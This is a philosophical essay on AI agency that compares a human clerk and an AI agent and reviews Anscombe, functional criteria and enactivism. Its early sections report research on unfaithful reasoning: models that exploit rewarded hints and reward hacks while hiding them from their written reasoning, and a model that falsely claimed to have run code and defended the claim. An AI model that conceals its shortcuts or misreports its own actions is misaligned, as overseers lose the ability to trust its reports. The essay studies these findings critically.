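Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this working includes what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

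The researchers also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In some cases they instead wrote long justifications for the wrong answer.

Training can also separate what a model does from what it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

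| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking.

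If a model's written reasoning were practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, it would help to make the action what it is, and we wouldn't expect the model to mention its shortcuts less while it kept taking them. But an agent can know what it is doing without saying so. A child whose parents punish her for announcing that she is about to take a biscuit may learn to take it quietly, and she still knows what she is doing. Chen and colleagues measured what models wrote without being asked, so their results show that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model answered as it did, but leave open whether something in the model registered the hint.

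Practical knowledge also doesn't require knowing how one does something. The man at the pump knows what he is doing even though he can't name the muscles he uses. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In fact, one pathway in the model had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model's account of its method was false, but that doesn't show that it lacked practical knowledge of what it was doing.

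### The planted word

Jack Lindsey tested a model's knowledge of its own internal states more directly in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept in a Claude model, added it to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when he had injected nothing.

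Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to Anscombe's question. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, but inserted "bread" as if the model had answered, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. In other trials, he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the point where the word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

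The text was the same in both conditions, so the model couldn't have been judging only by whether "bread" suited the sentence. It must have relied partly on its earlier internal states, which the detective can't do. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect. But the model accepted responsibility for a word it hadn't chosen, because the researcher had injected the concept of bread into its earlier states. The experiment therefore shows that the model has some access to a state that works like an intention, but the access is indirect enough that the model can be misled. Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, so its 20% shouldn't be taken as a limit on current models.

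### People make up reasons too

In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about why anyone would make them, and that an onlooker could apply those theories just as well.

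In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

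The models do resemble the shoppers, but neither pair of experiments is a matched comparison. The shoppers had to answer a direct question, while Chen's models only left something out. The hint was also a possible reason for an answer, because a professor's opinion is evidence, but being on the right is no reason to prefer a stocking. A model that follows a hint and argues from something else has misreported its reasons, whereas a shopper who says her stockings had a finer knit may be giving the reason she acted on, without knowing that their position made the knit look finer.

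The planted word and the swapped photographs are more alike because in both, a researcher substitutes a result that the subject didn't produce and asks for an explanation. The model correctly rejected "bread", but "bread" is an absurd response to a crooked painting, while the swapped faces were often similar. To compare them fairly, a researcher could replace the model's own word with one close in meaning, such as "tilted" for "slanted", and measure how often the model rejects it.

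### Could an experiment refute Anscombe?

Anscombe might have said that none of this contradicts her account. The shopper who was wrong about why she preferred a pair of stockings still knew, without observing herself, that she was choosing stockings. Much of what Nisbett and Wilson studied also concerns causes, which Anscombe distinguished from reasons, though she admitted that the distinction isn't always sharp.

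That defence works better for knowing what one is doing than for knowing why. Speaks points out that people can deceive themselves about their reasons, and he sees no way for Anscombe's definition to avoid this problem. If a man tells himself that he is visiting his aunt out of kindness when he is after her money, he is visiting her intentionally but is wrong about why. Peter Carruthers goes further, holding that we work out our own actions by the same processes we use for other people's, only with much more information. If he is right, people are closer to the detective than Anscombe believed, and a program that interprets its own record isn't doing something wholly different.

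*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* treats knowledge without observation as a logical category that Anscombe took over from Wittgenstein, not as a discovery about the mind. Newstead similarly stresses Anscombe's remark that it is "necessarily the rare exception" for someone to be wrong about what he is doing under its more immediate descriptions. On Newstead's reading, such errors must be rare because, if a person's accounts of what he was doing were usually wrong, we could no longer identify his actions as intentional under those descriptions.

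So an error rate could show that a particular being doesn't act intentionally, but it couldn't show that intentional action doesn't involve such knowledge. Models have sometimes been badly wrong about what they have done. In 2025, the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, which it had no means of doing, and defended the claim when questioned. The model was wrong about its own action under about as immediate a description as there is, rather than about hidden causes.

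The refund errand could be used for a more searching test. An engineer could add a forged letter to the AI agent's history, as sensible as the ones the agent wrote, and then ask the agent which letters it had meant to send and why. If the agent could pick out the forgery, it would have to be using something besides the written record. The clerk could take the same test with a forged letter in her file. She would probably spot the forgery if she had written the others that morning, but after a year she might well explain why she had sent it.

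## Can agency be defined by function alone?

Anscombe's account requires agents to know what they are doing, a requirement that is hard to verify for software and may be too strict even for people. Many researchers instead use a functional criterion, judging whether a system is an agent only by what its parts and states do. Some propose a single formal test, while others list the capacities an agent needs and ask how much of each a system has.

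### Responding to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that links situations to its actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to make a profit meets this definition because it would change them if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces a result, but it does not meet the definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

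Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The causal diagram is

choice → position → cheese.

Kenton and colleagues then add a second variable to each of the three, for the rule that governs it. The mouse's policy governs the choice, p governs the position, and q governs where the cheese is. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

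pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 with the original numbers. The same sum for other values gives:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In the third row the cheese is probably on the right, but the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should set off to the left. If the mouse adapts like this, the diagram gets two more arrows, from the rules for position and cheese back to the mouse's policy.

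The same method separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it wanted to be in that square for some other reason. This test provides a way to decide which part of an action is the purpose, which the lists of roles lacked, and it doesn't require asking the agent anything.

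The criterion also separates actions from happenings. The student who raises her arm would keep it down if the teacher announced that a raised hand meant a request to leave the room, but the tickled sleeper's arm would jerk whatever the result. The test of flexibility wrongly excluded the woman who presses a broken doorbell three times and walks away. She meets this criterion because she would have knocked if she had known the bell was broken.

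Davidson's nervous climber, who is holding another man on a rope, is a harder case. His grip loosens because he realises that letting go would drop the man. If he had known that a second rope held the man, he would have stayed calm and kept hold. So his slip depends on its consequences, although it isn't an action. We can still tell the slip from an action by imagining a different change. Suppose the rope ran through a clamp that opened when someone squeezed it. A climber who meant to drop the man would squeeze, but the nervous climber's hand would still go limp. A test for agency therefore needs more than one imagined change. Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that an experimenter can impose any relation between an action and its effects, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

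### Thermostats and trained systems

If someone replaced the heater in a room with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, so by this criterion the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Once training ends, the program's policy is fixed, and only retraining would adapt it to a world that works differently.

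A language model's parameters also stay fixed after training, but an AI agent built on one may adapt to a change that someone describes in its prompt. We could test this on the refund errand by having the manager mention that a fault in the mail system has swapped two suppliers' addresses. A clerk who wanted the refund would write to the other supplier's address. If the AI agent did so too, the business letters in its training text would hardly explain it. In another run, the manager could add that this supplier's credit notes can't be used against invoices. If the AI agent still asked for one, it would not be treating the credit note as a means to the money.

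If a response to new information counts as a change of policy for the clerk, it should count for the software in these tests. A sceptic could say that the software's policy hasn't changed, since the model is still the same function from prompts to outputs and the fault is only a new input. But we could describe the clerk the same way, because the state of her brain at nine in the morning determines how she would respond to every message she might receive.

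The criterion has two other awkward results. First, on the obvious choice of variables, a satnav is an agent because it reroutes drivers when it receives a report of a closed bridge. Second, when a person and a robot helper share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure counts them as one agent, which the researchers regard as a mistake to be fixed. The procedure could make the same mistake in the refund case by merging the manager with whichever worker she sent.

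### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A "device" description says how the system reacts to each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly efficiently. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

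They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. Described as an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made a wrong move. The odds in the table come from their probabilities.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
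|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |

An inefficient system can still be an agent on this test. The triangle that took 66 steps had better odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon, because the slower triangle's balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

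Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stop the water, so the test might classify it as an agent. Their own criterion excludes the rock because it also depends on what the rock would do in other circumstances.

The verdict can also depend on which descriptions the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle appeared to head for one balloon and then switch to another. The agent description predicted this path much better than the device description when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, but worse when they didn't. The agent description might also have done better for the wall-following triangle if the list of possible goals had included "stay close to a wall" and not only the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective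 probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to that goal. We have to make a decision before we can apply any of them.

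- **Boundary.** A stick in someone's hand may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.
- **Source.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, but a causal model supports that verdict only if it includes the right variables.
- **Goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to exclude such goals.
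- **Adjustment.** We can treat a rule that gives different outputs for different inputs as adaptive, or as a fixed rule that never adapts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these decisions a reference frame, and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame. Kenton and colleagues had already made a similar point about their own method. If an engineer studying the refund errand recorded the letters and the credit note but not the money, the method would identify the credit note as the AI agent's goal.

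Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track and still relative to her seat, but that doesn't make her speed arbitrary. Physics, however, has rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency yet, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

To compare people with machines, we need only use the same frame for both. If the AI agent includes its notes file, the clerk should include her notebook. If we trace the software's goals back through its training, we should trace hers back through her upbringing. Choosing a frame also doesn't let the observer decide the result. We might draw the boundary around the bank's rule for reversing duplicate transfers and leave out the programmers who wrote it. If the bank began charging more for each reversal than the transfer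 was worth, the rule would still reverse transfers, so it isn't an agent within that frame.

### Agents without minds, and agents made of people

In a 2004 paper, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave three criteria for being an agent. The system and its environment can affect each other (interactivity), the system can change its state without an immediate outside cause (autonomy), and its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Like Abel and colleagues, they treated agency as relative. For them, it depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account. One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. It is adaptable to someone who only watches a series of games and sees its play change, but not to someone who can also see that it updates its moves by one fixed procedure.

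None of the three criteria requires a goal, so they are very broad. A forest may well qualify, since it exchanges water and seeds with its surroundings, changes by itself from year to year, and responds differently to a second fire because of the first.

Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence". In 2023 he applied this to language models, which he thinks can complete tasks without any of the understanding a person would need. On his view, the AI agent in the refund case did act, although it didn't understand the refusal. Hattiangadi would agree that it understood nothing, and so conclude that it didn't act.

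In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit held that an agent has states that represent how things are, goals that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A small robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright meets these conditions. List and Pettit were mainly interested in groups such as companies, courts and political parties, which they thought could also meet the conditions.

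A company's views can differ from those of most of its directors. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to sue a supplier, and agree to sue only if the supplier owes the money and a lawsuit would be worth the cost. The first director believes both. The second believes that the supplier owes the money but that suing would cost too much. The third believes that the supplier doesn't owe the money, but that suing would be worth the cost if it did. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes suing. To act consistently, the company has to adopt a position on at least one of these questions that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit concluded that a group can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that we can't infer from its members' attitudes one question at a time.

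Companies are a useful precedent because people already hold them to contracts, and nobody invented the idea of a corporate agent to accommodate software. But human beings do all of a company's thinking. The precedent therefore shows that an agent need not be a single human being, but it doesn't settle whether an agent can exist with no human minds in it.

### Profiles instead of verdicts

Other researchers describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Goal-directedness is the minimum requirement. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over, but without a goal it wouldn't be an agent. Bacteria have goals in the minimal sense, since they reliably avoid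 harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out or restoring any particular state.

Dung distinguishes this minimum from goal-directed control, in which a system values an action by what it expects the action to lead to. The alternative is habit, in which the system has learned that the action is rewarded and no longer takes the outcome into account. Psychologists separate the two in animals by making the outcome less attractive. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food, and has since been made ill by that food, will keep pressing if it is acting from habit. Kenton and colleagues use a similar method, changing a consequence and watching the behaviour.

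The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Chai and Railton call these a "functional kind" because the capacities work together. For example, a system can't learn from a surprise unless it first expected something. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a very limited sort, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path.

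In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality so that regulators can match oversight to a system's properties. Sebo's scheme, as Facal reports it, has three levels of agency, each tied to different moral questions. Minimal agency may be enough to describe a wide range of living things, but moral status and responsibility have more to do with intentional and rational agency.

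| Account | What it requires | Kind of answer | A simple system that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Yes or no, at a level of abstraction | A machine that learns noughts and crosses |
| List and Pettit | Representations, goals, the capacity to act on both | Yes or no | A robot that rights cylinders |
| Dung | At least minimal goal-directedness, with four further dimensions | A profile | A bacterium |
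| Chai and Railton | Some of seven linked capacities | A profile | A sponge larva |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Four grades | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go |
| Sebo | Goal-directed behaviour, then beliefs and desires, then reflection on them | One of three levels | Many living things, at the lowest level |

All six accounts define agency without reference to species, but they disagree about where it starts. This disagreement is old. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995. The weak notion required autonomy, social ability, timely responses and initiative, while the stronger one added states such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings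 complained that attempts to find a single accepted definition had failed.

Any exact threshold on these scales would be arbitrary, but we can often compare two systems without one. Dung's rule is that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. We can apply this rule to the grades that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to four systems, all of them now old:

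| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5, whatever threshold we choose. We can't rank Claude against the car, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. If we dropped generality, the car would have more agency than Claude. The arbitrary choice is now which dimensions to include, rather than where to set the threshold. Chai and Railton defend their choice best, because they give a reason why the capacities they list belong together. Generality is useful to a regulator, but it is hard to see why a system that can do only one thing should be less of an agent when it does it.

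### The clerk and the AI agent

The next table combines dimensions from these lists to describe what each worker did on the refund errand and, where it matters, what else each could have done.

| Dimension | The clerk | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Tried another route after the refusal | Tried another route after the refusal |
| Autonomy | Waited for a request, then chose the steps; can also start tasks unasked | Waited for a request, then chose the steps; starts unasked only if someone has set up a trigger |
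| Efficacy | Wrote letters, which the supplier had to accept; could also have visited | Wrote letters, which the supplier had to accept |
| Planning | Read the contract first, then used it | Read the contract first, then used it |
| Learning | Will probably remember the clause next time | Will have the clause next time only if a file preserves it |
| Generality | Most office work, and physical tasks | Many tasks that need only a computer |
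| Acting for reasons | Yes, on nearly every theory | Disputed |

The two profiles are very similar for this errand and differ more in what else each worker could do. Some of those differences come from equipment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent's profile changes when someone adds tools or deploys it differently. If the company took away the AI agent's access to mail, its efficacy would drop sharply, but so would the clerk's if she were locked out of her account and couldn't leave her desk. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, likewise have less agency on this dimension, though he says they score high on all the others.

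We can fill in every row except the last from logs, letters and a list of tools. For Dung, acting for reasons requires beliefs that a system can combine flexibly and revise in response to evidence. He regards the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or reject them, as enough to make them one's own. These conditions are functional, so researchers could test an AI agent for them. But someone who thinks that having a reason also requires understanding or feeling will reject the test, whatever its result.

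### How goal-directed are language models?

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure only the second. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, and it needs several measurements because they are noisy. To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers first had it measure a single block as a separate task, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured that well throughout. As an invented example, suppose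 random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A model that was worse at measuring could score 1 with a shorter tower if it made full use of its abilities.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks of this kind. Most were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were using their abilities fully.

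Much stronger models have since replaced the eight that were tested. The method also assumes that a model's goal is the one in its instructions. A model that measures each block once may be making little effort to build the tallest tower, or it may be fully pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly. And since only models took the test, the scores can't show that people are more goal-directed. Many clerks who can read a contract carefully will also skim it when they are busy.

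In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square in text mazes. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and those with more walls. But when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance didn't change significantly. This suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

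They then put a locked door in the way. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short paths and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

Removing the door is the same kind of experiment as separating the mouse's position from the cheese. A system that valued the key only for opening the door should ignore the key when there is no door, and in most such runs the model did. The other runs look more like habit in Dung's sense, perhaps because keys in mazes are nearly always useful in the texts the model learned from. People who play video games also pick up keys they have no use for, so it would be worth testing human players on the same mazes before treating this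 behavior as peculiar to machines.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model, because a system may behave well to serve a hidden goal. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Knowing the map allows a fairer judgement of the model, since a wrong turn may be sensible given an error in the map. To find out whether the model used the map to choose its moves, researchers would still have to alter it and see whether the moves changed.

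### A high score with nobody there

Hattiangadi could accept all these measurements and still deny that anything in the maze was acting. Dung's account is compatible with part of her doubt. He defines his five dimensions without mentioning consciousness, so a being could in principle have the highest score on all of them and experience nothing. He thinks it is an open question whether such a being is really possible.

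He also assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceivable, reasoning that an account that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ from one another. This is a good reason to build the scale, but not evidence that anything artificial belongs on it. Grading computer models of the stomach could also be useful, even though none of them digests anything.

Dung says we can read his account in two ways. On the pragmatic reading, it is a tool for comparing systems, and the objection doesn't apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel need only this reading, because a regulator deciding how closely to supervise a self-driving car doesn't have to know whether the car itself is a subject. On the metaphysical reading, the account describes what agency really is, and its usefulness is evidence that it is true. The stomach example shows how weak that evidence can be against a critic who thinks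 the whole scale measures the wrong thing.

The complaint is stronger against "someone acted" than against "something acted". A company can sue a supplier even if it has no point of view, and a grammar of action may not require one for the role of agent. The functional criteria, particularly Kenton and colleagues', provide a test for that role. Rocks and thermostats fail it, while people, companies and perhaps some AI agents pass. Satnavs also pass, and anyone who finds that absurd believes that an agent needs something besides the right responses. If the clerk and the AI agent would respond alike to every change in the consequences of their actions, anyone who calls only one of them an agent has to point to a difference in what they are, such as that the clerk is alive and has something to lose.

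## Must an agent be alive or have goals of its own?

The most developed account of such a difference comes from enactivism, which explains minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Enactivism judges whether a system is an agent by what the system is. An enactivist can therefore accept that the AI agent would respond as the clerk does to every change in the consequences, and still see a difference between them. The errand can go well or badly for the clerk herself, but an errand run by the AI agent can do so only for someone else.

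### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a description that most definitions share, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. The paper draws three conditions for agency from this description.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because we find the grouping useful. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A cell avoids this problem because it makes the membrane that separates it from everything else.

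Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Spending energy can't be the test, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are in almost the same physical situation on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for those conditions:

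dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The equations for S and E treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry is in the last line, where the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time T. The diver brings about such a change when she pushes off with her legs and goes from solid ground to free fall, even though gravity then pulls her down.

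Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet's motion isn't normative, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they don't succeed or fail by any standard of hers. A cell's standard comes from what enactivists call precariousness. The cell falls apart unless its own activity keeps rebuilding it, so some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

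Barandiaran and colleagues tried the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

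The conditions separate actions from happenings without mentioning beliefs, intentions or human beings, which is exactly what a common grammar needs.

### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They concluded that a language model does not meet the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and because running it leaves it unchanged. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

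The model also fails on normativity, in their view, because nothing happens to it if it answers badly. Engineers chose the measure of error that defines success during its training. They call its output "purpose-structured", because the training text is full of people's purposes, but they deny that the model cares about reaching a goal. As evidence, they say that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but never "realize" them unprompted. This evidence is out of date, since reasoning models often correct themselves midway through a problem. The argument that the model has nothing at stake doesn't depend on this evidence.

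A model partly meets the asymmetry condition. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe it as then rolling downhill towards the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can partly reshape the landscape it rolls through. They concede that adding tools and memory strengthens this effect. The AI agent in the refund case therefore meets this condition better than a chatbot does, because its first letter led to the refusal that shaped its second.

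They call such a system a "library-that-talks". They also propose a vocabulary in which machines carry out operations, people perform actions, and "task" covers both. The clerk and the AI agent would then have completed the same task, though only the clerk acted. On this view, a common grammar is possible, but it would describe tasks rather than actions.

Facal reports that in Montreal in May 2026, Barandiaran restated the three conditions and described contemporary AI as a form of intelligence without agency. This reverses Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence". It also answers a dilemma that *Sense-Making Reconsidered* poses for enactivists, who long held that real competence in language requires the point of view of a living being. Language models are competent, so either they have a point of view without a living body or competence doesn't require one. Barandiaran accepts the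 second option. The drawback is that skilful use of language no longer counts as a sign of agency.

### Organisms that make themselves

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of why keeping oneself in existence should have anything to do with acting. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, and that composition depends on a membrane and pumps made of the same proteins and fats. Each part of the process helps produce another part that it depends on. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build the structures that channel its energy.

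For Jaeger, this circular process gives an organism its most basic goal, to go on existing, without anyone assigning it. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective and data from people, so it acts on someone's behalf "or it does not act at all".

Jaeger grants that a program can simulate self-production, but he doubts that the simulation would be alive, because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are made by reading the genes, so the "program" builds the machine that runs it. He is in effect claiming that simulating agency doesn't produce agency, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest any food. Jaeger also drew conclusions about what algorithms can do, such as that they can't deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems. The work that AI agents now do counts against those conclusions, but his claim about where goals come from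 is separate.

His argument explains why a cell has something to lose. It explains less clearly why the clerk does, since her cells gain nothing from a credit note. Barandiaran and Almendros fill this gap with habits. People's habits support one another, grow stronger with use, and together form an identity with its own norms. Someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, although his survival doesn't depend on it. The clerk may likewise reread contracts because she is a careful bookkeeper and wants to remain one.

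This makes the theory more plausible for people but makes software harder to exclude, because the norms no longer have to come from metabolism. For now, a clear difference remains. A habit fades if nobody exercises it, but a line in the AI agent's memory file, such as "read the contract before replying", stays there whether or not the agent follows it. An engineer could easily remove that difference by deleting every note the agent hadn't recently used. I doubt that any enactivist would accept the result as an agent, but the appeal to habits alone doesn't explain why not.

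### Could engineers build the missing conditions?

Reinforcement learning comes closer to agency than ordinary text prediction does. Clémence Bergerot, who uses reinforcement learning to study agency, applied nearly the same three conditions to it. According to Facal, she found that such systems meet each condition only in part. Their architecture determines the boundary between them and their environment, and their designers limit how they can influence that environment and specify the rewards they pursue. She also considered adding "empowerment", a measure of how much control a system has over its surroundings. This strengthens the system's influence but shifts attention from goals to control itself.

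*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives reinforcement learning some credit for normativity because evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction with its environment. A classical planning program, by contrast, only checks whether it has met a condition someone fixed in advance. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency.

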